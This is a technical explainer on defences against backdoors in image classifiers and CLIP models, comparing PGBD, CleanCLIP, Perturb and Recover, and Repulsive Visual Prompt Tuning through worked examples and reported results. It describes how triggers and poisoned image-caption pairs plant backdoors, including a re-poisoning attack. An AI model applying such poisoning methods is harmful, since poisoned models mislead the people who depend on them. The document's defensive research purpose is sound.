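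PGBD's direction to the target is (0, 4) − (4, 0) = (−4, 4). Its cosine with the sticker's real shift is 0.95, so the estimate is good. The first clean sign is offset from its prototype by (0, 1), and this offset has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction to the target. Training turns the offset away from the target. If the offset's length stays at 1 and the prototype does not move, the sign ends up at about (4.71, −0.71).

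If the sticker still adds (−2, 4), the stickered sign is now at (2.71, 3.29). "Speed limit" still leads, but only by 0.58, down from 3. To finish the repair, the push has to continue after PGBD updates the prototypes, or training has to weaken the sticker's shift as well.

For the second method, the smallest shift that moves both clean signs to or past the boundary with "speed limit" is (−2.5, 2.5), which points in the same direction as PGBD's vector. Adding it to the first sign gives (1.5, 3.5), where the network's probability for "stop" is only 0.12. One gradient step of size 0.1 on this shifted feature, with β = 1 and only the final layer changing, gives the weight vectors (1.13, 0.31) for "stop" and (−0.13, 0.69) for "speed limit". The real stickered sign at (2, 5) now scores 3.81 for "stop" and 3.19 for "speed limit", so the network classifies it correctly.

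In this step, the classifier has learned to give the right answer in the region to which the sticker sends stop signs, while the features have stayed where they were. This reduces the lead for real speed-limit signs from 4 to 1.53 at their prototype. The cross-entropy on unshifted images has to keep this lead from disappearing.

By contrast, PGBD's separation term changes only the layers that compute the features. It never tests the classifier on anything that resembles a triggered image, and whether the stickered sign ends up in the right class depends on the rest of training. Neither paper reports accuracy on triggered images, but training on shifted features at least trains the network directly to predict the source class.

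### When the estimated direction is wrong

PGBD uses only a direction, so an error in length does no harm, but choosing the wrong target class can. Suppose the defender in the example wrongly suspects a third class, whose prototype is at (5, −4). The direction becomes (1, −4), and the term moves the clean sign to about (3.76, 0.97). The stickered sign moves to (1.76, 4.97), and the lead of "speed limit" grows from 3 to 3.21.

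A third variant of PGBD reconstructs a trigger, adds it to clean images, and uses the resulting shift of each prototype in place of V_c. The defence is weaker when this estimate is poor. ASR was still 56.67% for face masks after the defence. In the all-to-all BadNets attack, ASR was 30.15% and clean accuracy fell from 89.58% to 63.22%. For Sig on CIFAR-10, the preprint reports an ASR of 7.51% with the reconstructed trigger and 1.12% with the real one.

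Training on shifted features requires estimating both the direction and the length of the shift. If the estimated shift in the example were (−1.5, 1.5), the same gradient step would leave the stickered sign with a score of 2.88 for "stop" and 4.13 for "speed limit". Requiring one shift to move every clean image helps because it makes the estimated shift longer than most images need.

Iwahana and colleagues tested the effect of using the wrong class by applying a randomly chosen class's shift at each training step, so the shift was correct in about one step in ten on CIFAR-10 and one in 200 on Tiny-ImageNet. Average ASR rose only from 2.43% to 4.73% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.41% to 3.94% on Tiny-ImageNet, although it reached 20.23% for one attack on Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 58.88% to 53.81%. Shifts towards the wrong classes evidently give some protection, perhaps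 because they widen the gaps between all classes, but they reduce accuracy more than the correct shift does.

The random version may also be better when there are several target classes. The search for one unusually short shift assumes a single target, but in an all-to-all attack every class is a target, so there may be no class that stands out. Iwahana and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

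## Moving embeddings up to a threshold: Perturb and Recover

The defences that estimate a shift towards the target class rely on a classifier with a fixed list of classes. CLIP has no such list, because users write the classes as captions after training. Perturb and Recover (PAR), which Singh and colleagues designed for CLIP, does not estimate the trigger or the target class. It pushes the embeddings of clean images and captions away from their positions in the original model until they have moved a set distance on average.

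### CLIP and its backdoors

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and scales the output of each to length 1. OpenAI trained its published models on 400 million pairs of images and captions. For a batch of such pairs, write s_ij for the inner product of the i-th image's embedding and the j-th caption's. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(s_ii/T) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/T) ],

where T is a temperature that training adjusts along with the weights. A matching term compares each caption with all the images, and the CLIP loss averages the two. Suppose an image has an inner product of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the only other caption in the batch. With T = 0.1, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Training lowers the loss by drawing matching pairs together and driving the others apart.

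To classify an image, the user turns each class name into a caption, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some training images and replacing their captions with captions about bananas. Training then draws any image with the trigger towards the banana captions. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) say that 75 poisoned pairs out of 3 million can be enough. They also measured how far a trigger moves an image's embedding, using 500 photographs with and without a faint overlay as the trigger. The average squared distance between the two versions was 1.62 in a backdoored model and 0.4 in an unpoisoned one, which correspond to mean cosine similarities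 of 0.19 and 0.8.

### CleanCLIP and the triggers it misses

CleanCLIP, the defence that Bansal and colleagues propose, fine-tunes both encoders on clean pairs with the loss

L_CLIP + λ L_aug.

The second term works within each encoder. It pulls an image's embedding towards that of a heavily altered copy and pushes it away from altered copies of other images, and it treats captions the same way. The alterations come from standard collections, AutoAugment for images and EDA for text. The term is meant to break the false link between trigger and caption by making the encoder learn what an image shows independently of its caption. In the experiment above, CleanCLIP reduced the distance between clean and triggered versions from 1.62 to 0.57.

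Singh and colleagues suspected that this works only when the alterations resemble the trigger. The usual patch and overlay triggers in tests on CLIP consist of random noise, which heavy alterations may happen to disrupt. The team therefore built triggers with a regular structure:

- The stripe patch is a 16 × 16 square of one-pixel stripes in random, fully saturated colours.
- The stripe overlay covers the whole image with such stripes, blended in at a weight of only 0.03.
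- The triangle overlay uses low-contrast triangles at a weight of 0.15.
- The text overlay prints the word "Watermarked" in red at a weight of 0.5.

On a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 19.5% for the noise overlay and 61.8% for the stripe overlay. When Singh and colleagues added stripes to CleanCLIP's set of alterations, ASR for the stripe overlay fell to 0.1%, but ASR for the text overlay fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. Training against one structured trigger therefore gave little protection against another. Increasing λ, even to 1000, left ASR for the stripe patch roughly constant while clean accuracy declined.

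### The PAR loss

PAR keeps the CLIP loss and replaces the augmentation term with a distance from the original model. Let φ(x) be the new embedding of a clean image x, and φ_P(x) its embedding in a frozen copy of the original model. For a batch of B images, the mean squared distance is

S_φ = (1/B) Σ ‖φ(x) − φ_P(x)‖².

S_ψ is the same quantity for the captions and the text encoder. The loss is

L_PAR = L_CLIP − ½ ( [S_φ ≤ τ] S_φ + [S_ψ ≤ τ] S_ψ ),

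where a square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold τ is a squared distance here and has nothing to do with the temperature in MCLDef's loss.

Because all embeddings have length 1, S_φ equals 2 − 2c_φ, where c_φ is the mean cosine between new and original image embeddings. Half of S_φ is then 1 − c_φ. With c_ψ as the mean cosine for captions, the loss below the threshold becomes

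L_PAR = L_CLIP + c_φ + c_ψ − 2.

PAR therefore adds the two mean cosines to the CLIP loss, each with a separation weight of 1, so τ is the only number left to choose in the loss. The push stops when S_φ reaches τ, at a mean cosine of 1 − τ/2.

| Threshold τ | Mean cosine | Angle with that cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | −0.075 | 94° |
| 2.25 | −0.125 | 97° |
| 2.3 | −0.15 | 99° |
| 3.4 | −0.7 | 134° |

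Singh and colleagues use a default threshold of 2.15, which requires a large movement. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so replacing an encoder with an unrelated one would give a squared distance of about 2, slightly less than PAR requires. The default also exceeds the 1.62 by which the trigger displaced images in the model Bansal and colleagues studied, although that was a different network.

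The threshold applies to the batch mean, so once the mean exceeds it, the push stops for every image, including those that have hardly moved. The two encoders have separate conditions, so the push on the captions can continue after the push on the images has stopped.

As with other cosine terms, the push on an image is zero at the start and strongest at 90°. It stays close to full strength until the threshold (99.7% at 94°), then drops to zero once the image crosses it.

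### What happens during training

PAR trains for ten epochs on 250,000 clean pairs, which takes about 1,200 steps with batches of 2,048 pairs. The learning rate starts at 0.00003, falls linearly to a tenth of that over the first five epochs, then declines almost to zero over the rest. Most of the movement can therefore happen early, and the later steps make finer corrections.

Singh and colleagues plot the two parts of the loss for a ResNet-50 model with the text-overlay backdoor. At first the distance from the original model grows and the CLIP loss rises quickly, while ASR falls. Once the distance reaches the threshold, the "recover" stage begins, and the CLIP loss starts to fall while ASR continues to decline.

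From then on the distance looks constant. Above the threshold only the CLIP loss acts, and it can draw the embeddings back towards the original model, where clean loss was low. Singh and colleagues report that the mean for a batch occasionally drops to 2.15 or below, and the push then resumes for that batch. The threshold therefore keeps the repaired model at about the chosen distance.

Rotating all the embeddings together would satisfy the threshold but leave the backdoor intact. It would not change the CLIP loss, which depends only on the temperature and the inner products between images and captions. The rise in the CLIP loss is therefore also some evidence that training does not simply rotate the embeddings, at least initially, although nothing in the training loss guarantees this.

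### Results on ResNet-50

Singh and colleagues planted every backdoor in the table below except BadCLIP by training OpenAI's pretrained model for five epochs on 400,000 image-caption pairs from CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images. In 2,000 of these pairs (0.5%), the image contained the trigger and the caption mentioned a banana. For BadCLIP, they used a model that the attack's developers had poisoned and published. The clean pairs for the repair came from a separate part of CC3M.

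The team chose τ using only the stripe patch on ResNet-50. They looked for a value that gave PAR about the same clean accuracy as CleanCLIP, settled on 2.15, and kept it for the other attacks and CLIP models. They also tuned CleanCLIP on the stripe patch, which matters because its results depend heavily on its settings and differ between papers. The table gives zero-shot results, in percent, on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes.

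| Trigger | ASR before | ASR, CleanCLIP | ASR, PAR | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, CleanCLIP | Clean accuracy, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2 | 14.5 | 6.3 | 57.5 | 53.0 | 53.3 |
| Stripe patch | 99.8 | 62.3 | 42.4 | 57.6 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Noise overlay | 99.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 53.4 | 53.6 |
| Stripe overlay | 95.6 | 61.8 | 0.1 | 57.6 | 53.1 | 53.5 |
| Triangle overlay | 85.7 | 48.7 | 10.3 | 57.4 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
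| Text overlay | 95.6 | 42.4 | 18.1 | 56.9 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| WaNet | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 52.9 | 54.4 |
| BadCLIP | 98.8 | 40.1 | 30.4 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 |

With clean accuracy nearly equal, PAR did at least as well as CleanCLIP in every row and far better on the stripe overlay. But with the stripe patch, the model still classified more than two in five images as bananas, even though the team had chosen τ using this attack. Clean accuracy fell by 3.3 to 5.2 points.

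ASR for the stripe patch also varied, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points over three runs, which Singh and colleagues call marginal. PAR's 20-point advantage over CleanCLIP in the table is much larger, but it depended on the target class. When the attacker's target was "refrigerator", ASR was 34.4% with PAR and 37.7% with CleanCLIP, a difference that could easily be chance. When the target was "strawberry", ASR was 28.8% with PAR and 72.9% with CleanCLIP.

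PAR removed the stripe overlay almost completely but left much of the stripe patch, and the same happened with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small squares. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* offers a possible reason, having found that patch triggers mainly affect CLIP's attention heads, which combine information from different parts of an image, while triggers spread over the whole image mainly affect the multi-layer perceptrons, which process each part separately. PAR's distance term might disturb one kind of component more than the other, but Singh and colleagues did not test this.

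### Whether triggered images find their captions again

A repaired model with a low ASR may still fail to recognise what a triggered image shows. Singh and colleagues report a measure close to triggered accuracy, based on a task called retrieval. The model receives a photograph from COCO, a collection of captioned images, and ranks the captions by their similarity to it. The table shows the percentage of photographs for which a correct caption ranked first, with ResNet-50.

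| Trigger | Triggered images, before | Triggered images, CleanCLIP | Triggered images, PAR | Clean images, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 1.1 | 32.5 | 37.4 | 44.4 |
| Stripe patch | 0.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 44.7 |
| Noise overlay | 0.5 | 18.4 | 39.6 | 44.9 |
| Stripe overlay | 0.9 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 44.0 |
| WaNet | 0.0 | 23.1 | 24.7 | 45.3 |
| BadCLIP | 0.4 | 16.3 | 23.2 | 45.3 |

After PAR, triggered images retrieved their correct captions more often than after CleanCLIP, but less often than clean images did. ASR alone can hide this gap. For the stripe overlay, ASR on ImageNet was 0.1%, but the correct caption ranked first for only 27.9% of triggered images, compared with 44.0% of clean ones. At a weight of 0.03, the stripes change a pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, so they should hardly obscure the image. The trigger probably still disturbs the embedding, even though it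 no longer leads to "banana". Testing an unpoisoned model on the same images would show how much of the gap comes from the stripes themselves.

ASR in retrieval counts an attack as successful if a caption with the target appears among the top five. After PAR, this rate was 91.5% for the triangle overlay on ViT-B/32, a CLIP model with a small vision transformer, while ASR on ImageNet was 15.9%. The top-five rule makes it easier for an attack to succeed, but it cannot explain the whole difference, since the two rates were almost equal for the stripe patch on the same model. A correct caption came first for only 2.1% of the images with triangles. The backdoor had largely survived, which would not have been clear from the ImageNet test alone.

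### Raising the threshold

Singh and colleagues increased τ on ViT-B/32 for the two triggers against which PAR had performed worst on that model. In each pair of percentages, the first is for ImageNet and the second is for COCO retrieval. Clean accuracy on COCO is the share of images with a correct caption among the top five.

| Trigger | τ | Mean cosine at the threshold | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
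| Stripe patch | 2.15 | −0.075 | 50.1 / 53.5 | 54.4 / 69.5 |
| Stripe patch | 2.25 | −0.125 | 44.2 / 48.8 | 53.4 / 68.6 |
| Stripe patch | 2.3 | −0.15 | 40.6 / 42.3 | 52.3 / 65.0 |
| Triangle overlay | 2.15 | −0.075 | 15.6 / 91.5 | 54.9 / 70.2 |
| Triangle overlay | 2.25 | −0.125 | 14.7 / 94.0 | 54.4 / 68.3 |
| Triangle overlay | 2.3 | −0.15 | 12.1 / 89.2 | 53.8 / 67.6 |

For the stripe patch, a higher threshold reduced ASR on ImageNet by 9.5 points, clean accuracy by 2.1 points and retrieval accuracy by 4.5 points. For the triangles, retrieval ASR stayed near 90% throughout this range, so moving the embeddings further barely helped. On ResNet-50, however, Singh and colleagues' trade-off curve shows that a sufficiently high threshold removes the stripe-patch backdoor completely, with some loss of clean accuracy.

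A defender without the trigger cannot plot such a curve for ASR, but can measure clean accuracy and raise τ until the drop in accuracy becomes unacceptable. The team chose 2.15 in a similar way, by matching CleanCLIP's accuracy. This method limits the drop in accuracy but does not control how much of the backdoor is removed.

The same threshold can also reduce clean accuracy more in another network. ViT-L/14, a CLIP model with a larger vision transformer, lost 7.7 points of clean accuracy with the stripe patch (from 73.5% to 65.8%) and 8.5 points with the text overlay (from 73.7% to 65.2%). ASR fell from 100% to 0.0% with the patch and from 99.3% to 17.0% with the overlay. CleanCLIP left ASR above 83% for both triggers but kept about three more points of clean accuracy, so the two defences were not compared at equal clean accuracy.

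SigLIP is a relative of CLIP whose loss is computed separately for each image–caption pair. Singh and colleagues raised τ to 3.4 for SigLIP because its loss has a different scale, but they didn't search for the best value. Their reasoning is doubtful, because distances between unit vectors have the same range in both models, so a different loss scale would seem to call for a different separation weight rather than a different threshold. At this threshold, which corresponds to a mean cosine of −0.7, PAR reduced ASR on ImageNet from 99.4% to 30.9% for the text overlay and from 99.8% to 36.6% for the stripe patch. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by about five points, but retrieval accuracy fell by more than ten, and retrieval ASR was still about 60% for both triggers.

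### What the clean data contribute

PAR needs a lot of clean data by the standards of image classifiers. On ResNet-50 with the stripe patch, 250,000 pairs gave an ASR of 42.4% and clean accuracy of 53.0%. With 100,000 pairs, ASR was 56.0% and clean accuracy 48.8%, and with 50,000 they were 76.8% and 48.4%. The stripe overlay was easier to remove. 100,000 pairs reduced its ASR to 0.5%, though clean accuracy also fell, to 48.1%. If training stayed at ten epochs, the smaller sets also gave PAR fewer steps to move the embeddings and recover accuracy.

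The image-caption pairs can be artificial, as in SynthCLIP, a collection of captions with images generated by a text-to-image model. The following results, in percent, are for ViT-B/32 with τ = 2.15.

| Trigger | Clean data | ASR, ImageNet | ASR, COCO | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | Clean accuracy, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe patch | 250,000 real pairs | 50.1 | 53.5 | 54.4 | 69.5 |
| Stripe patch | 250,000 synthetic pairs | 15.9 | 22.6 | 50.0 | 71.0 |
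| Stripe patch | 500,000 synthetic pairs | 3.7 | 8.8 | 48.0 | 69.4 |
| Text overlay | 250,000 real pairs | 37.3 | 45.4 | 56.1 | 70.2 |
| Text overlay | 250,000 synthetic pairs | 5.9 | 15.1 | 49.5 | 70.2 |
| Text overlay | 500,000 synthetic pairs | 5.2 | 11.0 | 49.3 | 70.2 |

Synthetic pairs removed much more of the backdoor than real ones did. Retrieval accuracy held up, possibly because SynthCLIP has better captions, but ImageNet accuracy fell by a further 4.4 to 6.8 points. The shift from real photographs to generated images may itself have helped erase the trigger, since it forces the encoders to change in ways that real data do not.

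Singh and colleagues also tested what happens if the supposedly clean data, which came from the web, contain some poison. They mixed 50 images with the stripe overlay into the 250,000 pairs (0.02%). The repair still removed most of the backdoor, but ASR on ImageNet rose from 0.1% to 10.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50.8%.

### Unpoisoned and re-poisoned models

Applying PAR as a precaution reduces accuracy even when the model has no backdoor. On an unpoisoned ResNet-50 model, it lowered ImageNet accuracy from 59.6% to 54.3% and retrieval accuracy from 72.8% to 70.0%.

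Some of the accuracy loss evidently comes from fine-tuning on a narrower set of captions rather than from the separation term. In the ResNet-50 table, the models that Singh and colleagues poisoned themselves had an accuracy of about 57% to 58% before any repair, roughly two points below the unpoisoned model. They lost those two points during five epochs of ordinary CLIP training on CC3M, in which almost all the pairs were clean.

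An attacker who knows about PAR could try to exploit its dependence on distance. Singh and colleagues repaired a model backdoored with the stripe overlay, then poisoned it again. When PAR starts from this re-poisoned model, the first backdoored model is far away and has a low clean loss, so returning to it would satisfy both parts of PAR's loss. PAR did not return to it, and ASR fell from 98.0% to 0.1%, as it had in the first repair. But the two repairs together reduced clean accuracy from 58.6% to 48.2%. The test used only the stripe overlay, which PAR removes easily.

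Nearly all these experiments added the backdoor to a model already trained on 400 million pairs, and a backdoor learned from the start might be harder to remove. Singh and colleagues tested this once by training a small model from scratch on data poisoned with the noise overlay. PAR reduced the model's ASR from 91.3% to 0.0%, but its ImageNet accuracy was only about 6%, so the result is weak evidence that PAR would work on useful models.

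### Does any large movement remove a backdoor?

Singh and colleagues attribute PAR's success to controlled movement away from the original model. However, any sufficiently large movement might work, and raising the learning rate could be a simpler way to produce one. CleanCLIP provides a test because it has no term that rewards distance. The figures are percentages for the stripe patch on ResNet-50.

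| Learning rate | Epochs | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 5 | 89.1 | 55.5 |
| 0.00002 | 5 | 62.3 | 53.0 |
| 0.00002 | 10 | 33.0 | 49.7 |
| 0.00003 | 5 | 16.8 | 49.8 |

Tripling the learning rate without changing the loss cut ASR from 89.1% to 16.8%, so the sceptic is partly right. Singh and colleagues accept this. Because a λ of 1000 had no such effect, they conclude that CleanCLIP removes this backdoor by damaging the original model rather than through its augmentation term.

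The same suspicion applies to PAR, which starts at the highest of these learning rates. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the schedule, the team ran PAR with CleanCLIP's schedule. Each cell in this table gives ASR and then clean accuracy, in percent.

| Trigger | CleanCLIP | PAR, CleanCLIP's schedule | PAR, own schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe patch | 62.3 / 53.0 | 51.5 / 53.1 | 42.4 / 53.0 |
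| Stripe overlay | 61.8 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 55.1 | 0.1 / 53.5 |

On the same schedule, PAR had a lower ASR for both triggers and lost no more accuracy, keeping two points more with the stripe overlay. This is the best evidence that PAR does more than a high learning rate. But the schedule also accounts for 25 points of ASR with the stripe overlay, which is hard to reconcile with Singh and colleagues' statement that it has little effect. With the stripe patch, changing the method and changing the schedule each lowered ASR by about ten points, not much more than the variation between runs.

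PAR's mild augmentations complicate the comparison further. During training, PAR adds random noise to about half of the images and blanks out a small patch in about half. With only the blanked patches, ASR for the stripe overlay was 18.7%, and adding the noise lowered it to 0.1%. The noise therefore contributes to the defence, even though PAR avoids the strong augmentations that CleanCLIP uses. The published tables don't include a run with PAR's schedule and augmentations but no distance term, so they don't show directly how much that term contributes.

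Other results suggest that moving the embeddings or damaging the model is not enough by itself to remove a backdoor. PAR with 50,000 clean pairs reduced accuracy by more than nine points, but the stripe patch still had an ASR of 76.8%. CleanCLIP with a very large λ also damaged the model without removing the backdoor. In the first table above, two CleanCLIP runs reached almost the same clean accuracy, yet one had twice the ASR of the other. On ViT-B/32, real and synthetic data gave very different results with the same threshold.

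The direction of the movement therefore seems to matter as well as its size. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task* (2025) supports this. It reports that backdoors in CLIP models are largely separate from ordinary skills in weight space, and that a method that isolates the backdoor's part can erase it with little effect on clean performance. PAR requires the same average distance for every backdoor and has no step that identifies a backdoor-specific direction, so the CLIP loss, the data and the noise determine where the embeddings go.

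## Repelling features layer by layer: Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning

Perturb and Recover retrains both of CLIP's encoders on 250,000 image-caption pairs. Zhang and colleagues' Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning (RVPT) keeps both encoders frozen and trains a small set of added vectors on a few labelled images per class. Like Perturb and Recover, it pushes features away from their original values, but at several layers of the image encoder and with no limit on the distance.

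### Visual prompt tuning

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. In every layer, attention updates each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (2022) adds extra tokens, called prompts, and training adjusts their values while leaving the network's own weights unchanged. The shallow version adds prompts only at the first layer, while the deep version gives every layer its own set. In ViT-Base, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, using sets of 50 prompts with 768 numbers each adds 0.04% to the parameter count in the shallow version and 0.53% in the deep one.

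RVPT uses the deep version but leaves the earliest layers without prompts. With 50 prompts per layer, it trains 0.27% of CLIP's parameters.

Prompts influence an image's tokens through attention. Take one attention head in the first layer that has prompts, and let o be its output for some token without them. Adding prompts changes the output to

(1 − β) o + β p,

where β is the share of attention that the prompts receive and p is the weighted average of what they contribute. Suppose a sticker on a stop sign receives 40% of a token's attention. If the prompts take a β of 0.75, the sticker's share falls to 10%, but the share of every other patch also falls to a quarter of its old value. At this first step, the prompts cannot single out the sticker for that token. They can do so in later layers, because the altered tokens distribute their attention differently there.

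Prompt tuning is cheap, but it does not remove the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts with the classification loss alone on a CLIP model that BadCLIP had poisoned, and ASR was still 98.14%. (The slides that Zhang and colleagues prepared for the NeurIPS conference give 96.66%.)

### Perturbation resistivity

A defender who cannot identify the trigger's features could instead try to discard every feature that the task does not need, in the hope that the trigger's features go with them. This is the idea behind RVPT, and Zhang and colleagues support it with a measure they call perturbation resistivity. For an image x, a changed copy x′ and the features f_l at layer l, it is

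PR_l = cos(f_l(x), f_l(x′)).

The change can be a small disturbance or the trigger itself. A value near 1 means the layer hardly responds to the change, while a low value means the layer encodes it.

Zhang and colleagues compared this measure across the layers of a backdoored CLIP model, the same model after each kind of prompt tuning, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. They conclude that CLIP is easy to backdoor because it encodes many visual features that do not help predict the dataset's classes, including small perturbations and triggers.

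CLIP's training may explain this. A caption may mention the background, the lighting or printed text, so an encoder trained to match images to captions benefits from recording them. A classifier trained on labels can ignore anything that doesn't help distinguish the classes.

It is harder to establish that CLIP's general tendency to pick up detail made the attack possible. Bansal and colleagues' measurements on backdoored and unpoisoned CLIP models show that poisoning itself lowers resistivity to a trigger. Low resistivity to the trigger is therefore partly a result of the backdoor, and does not by itself show what made the attack possible.

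High resistivity can mislead too. An encoder that gives every image the same features has a resistivity of 1 and is useless. How high the value must be to rule out a successful trigger depends on the gap between class scores. Let u and u′ be the final embeddings of a clean image and its triggered version, and s and t the embeddings of the captions for the source class and the target class, all of length 1. The trigger changes the difference between the two scores by

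(u′ − u)·(t − s) ≤ ‖u′ − u‖ ‖t − s‖.

If the source caption leads by 0.1 and the captions lie 0.6 apart, the trigger has to move the embedding by at least 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, to put the target caption ahead. That distance corresponds to a cosine of 0.986, so a resistivity above this value would guarantee that the trigger fails in this case. At any lower value, the outcome depends on the direction of the movement.

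### The RVPT loss

RVPT minimises

L = L_CE + α · (1/N) Σ_l cos(f_l(x), f_l⁰(x)),

averaged over the clean images. L_CE is the cross-entropy, with the image's similarity to each class caption as the score of that class. The features f_l come from the network with prompts, and f_l⁰ from the original network without them. The sum runs over the N layers at which RVPT applies the repulsion, and α is the separation weight, which Zhang and colleagues set to 2.

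Each cosine compares the same clean image in two networks, whereas perturbation resistivity compares two versions of an image in one network. RVPT does not optimise resistivity directly, but resistivity is supposed to rise as the prompted features move away from the original ones.

Because the text encoder is frozen, training cannot satisfy the separation term by reversing every image and caption embedding together. The caption embeddings stay fixed, so the cross-entropy rises if an image's final embedding moves closer to another class's caption than to its own. The later layers are also frozen, apart from their prompts, so they cannot learn to undo an arbitrary rotation of the features they receive.

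### Why this could suppress an unseen trigger

Suppose a clean stop sign has the original features (1, 1, 0). The first number encodes the information the task needs, the second encodes irrelevant detail such as background texture, and the third responds only to the attacker's sticker. The score for "stop" is twice the first number, and the score for "speed limit" is the third. With the sticker, the features are (1, 1, 4), so the model predicts "speed limit", which scores 4, over "stop", which scores 2.

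1. Cross-entropy protects the first number, because the network needs it to recognise clean stop signs. It does not protect the second.

2. The repulsion lowers the cosine between the new and old features on clean images. Changing the clean features from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0.2, 0) reduces this cosine from 1 to 0.83 and costs nothing in classification, so training favours such a change.

3. The third number is zero on every clean image, in both networks. It contributes nothing to either part of the loss, and no gradient acts on it directly.

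4. The trigger therefore weakens only if the mechanism that reduces irrelevant detail also reduces the response to the sticker. If the prompts scale the second and third numbers by the same factor of 0.2, the stickered sign has features (1, 0.2, 0.8), and "stop" wins by 2 to 0.8. If the third number has a path of its own, it stays at 4 and the backdoor survives.

RVPT depends on the fourth step, which is a conjecture. It is plausible because prompts that draw attention away from image patches weaken many visual details at once. The experiments show that adding the repulsion to prompt tuning removes the backdoor in the cases tested, and Zhang and colleagues report that it also raises perturbation resistivity. Neither result shows which features the prompts removed, or that the trigger disappeared because it shared a path with those features.

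The loss also has solutions that leave the backdoor in place. Suppose the original features are (1, 0) for a clean stop sign and (0, 1) for the same sign with a sticker, and the larger number decides between "stop" and "speed limit". If the prompts add (−3, −3) to the features of every image, these become (−2, −3) and (−3, −2). The clean feature's cosine with its original is now −0.55, so the repulsion has succeeded, and perturbation resistivity has risen from 0 to 0.92. But the model still classifies the clean sign as "stop" and the stickered one as "speed limit". Prompts can easily produce a constant shift like this, because their own contribution can be the same for every image.

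### What RVPT achieved

Zhang and colleagues tuned the prompts with 16 labelled images per class. For ImageNet's thousand classes, that is 16,000 images, 6.4% of the number of pairs (250,000) that full fine-tuning uses. They tested six attacks, including BadCLIP.

RVPT reduced BadCLIP's ASR on ImageNet from 99.83% to 2.76%, with clean accuracy at 61.81%. Prompt tuning without the repulsion had higher clean accuracy, 64.32%, but hardly affected the backdoor. The two versions differ only in the separation term, so comparing them isolates its effect better than most tests in the field do. The term lowered ASR by 95 points and clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

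This ASR is far below the 30.4% that BadCLIP retained after Perturb and Recover on a ResNet-50 model, but the comparison is not fair. The image encoders differ, and RVPT used labelled images of the classes it was tested on. Perturb and Recover used only general captions and was designed to preserve CLIP for any use.

Besides ASR, Zhang and colleagues measured triggered accuracy, which they call poisoned accuracy. In RVPT, only the cross-entropy loss rewards predicting the source class, and it is computed only on clean images. The model assigns triggered images to their source classes to the extent that the prompted encoder gives them features close to those of their clean versions.

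### Separation weight, data and depth

Setting α to 0 turns RVPT into ordinary prompt tuning, so the comparison above also gives two points on the curve for α: an ASR of 98.14% at 0 and of 2.76% at 2. How much classification loss could a weight of 2 cost? Write CE_R and c_R for the cross-entropy and mean cosine that RVPT reaches, and CE_V and c_V for those of ordinary prompt tuning. If RVPT finds a solution at least as good by its own loss, then

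CE_R − CE_V ≤ 2(c_V − c_R).

For example, a fall in the mean cosine from 0.8 to 0 would allow the cross-entropy to rise by up to 1.6, which would divide the typical probability of the correct class by about five. The small fall in clean accuracy suggests that the network could move its features a long way with a much smaller rise in cross-entropy, as one would expect if many of CLIP's features are unnecessary for ImageNet.

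The number of labelled images limits which features the cross-entropy can protect. If a feature matters only for unusual pictures of a class, such as a stop sign partly hidden by a branch, and no such picture is among the 16, the repulsion treats that feature as irrelevant detail. Fewer images therefore make it harder to tell which features the task doesn't need. A larger set protects more of CLIP's features, but it may also protect those the trigger relies on.

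Zhang and colleagues also varied the depth at which the prompts begin, and chose a depth of 3. Starting earlier lets training influence more layers, but it also changes the basic visual information that early layers pass to later ones, whose frozen weights were trained on the original features. If the prompts start very late, the trigger may already have spread from its own patch to the tokens that represent the whole image.

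### The margin

An unlimited repulsion can go past the point where irrelevant detail has disappeared. In the three-number example, reducing the second number to 0 gives a cosine of 0.71 with the original features, but reversing it to −1 gives a cosine of 0, which the loss prefers. Zhang and colleagues tested a limit by replacing each cosine with

max(cos(f_l(x), f_l⁰(x)), m).

Once the cosine is at or below the margin m, this expression is constant and the push stops. With m = 0.71, the push in the example would stop once the detail is removed. Setting m = 1 gives no repulsion, because a cosine cannot exceed 1 and the expression is always constant, while setting m = −1 allows full repulsion.

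A larger m weakens the push here, unlike the margin in a hinge loss on distance, where a larger value strengthens it.

Zhang and colleagues found that raising m increased both ASR and clean accuracy. At m = 1, the method is ordinary prompt tuning, with clean accuracy of 64.32% and an almost intact backdoor. Full repulsion gives clean accuracy of 61.81% and an ASR of 2.76%. They chose full repulsion, accepting the loss of 2.5 points in clean accuracy. This makes sense for a defender who expects an attack like BadCLIP and cares mainly about ImageNet, but the tradeoff looks worse on other images.

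### The cost on changed data

ImageNet-A consists of real photographs of ImageNet classes, chosen because a standard classifier got them wrong. When Zhang and colleagues tuned RVPT on ImageNet and tested it on this set, clean accuracy fell by almost half, from 31.47% to 16.52%. The ImageNet result doesn't show this loss.

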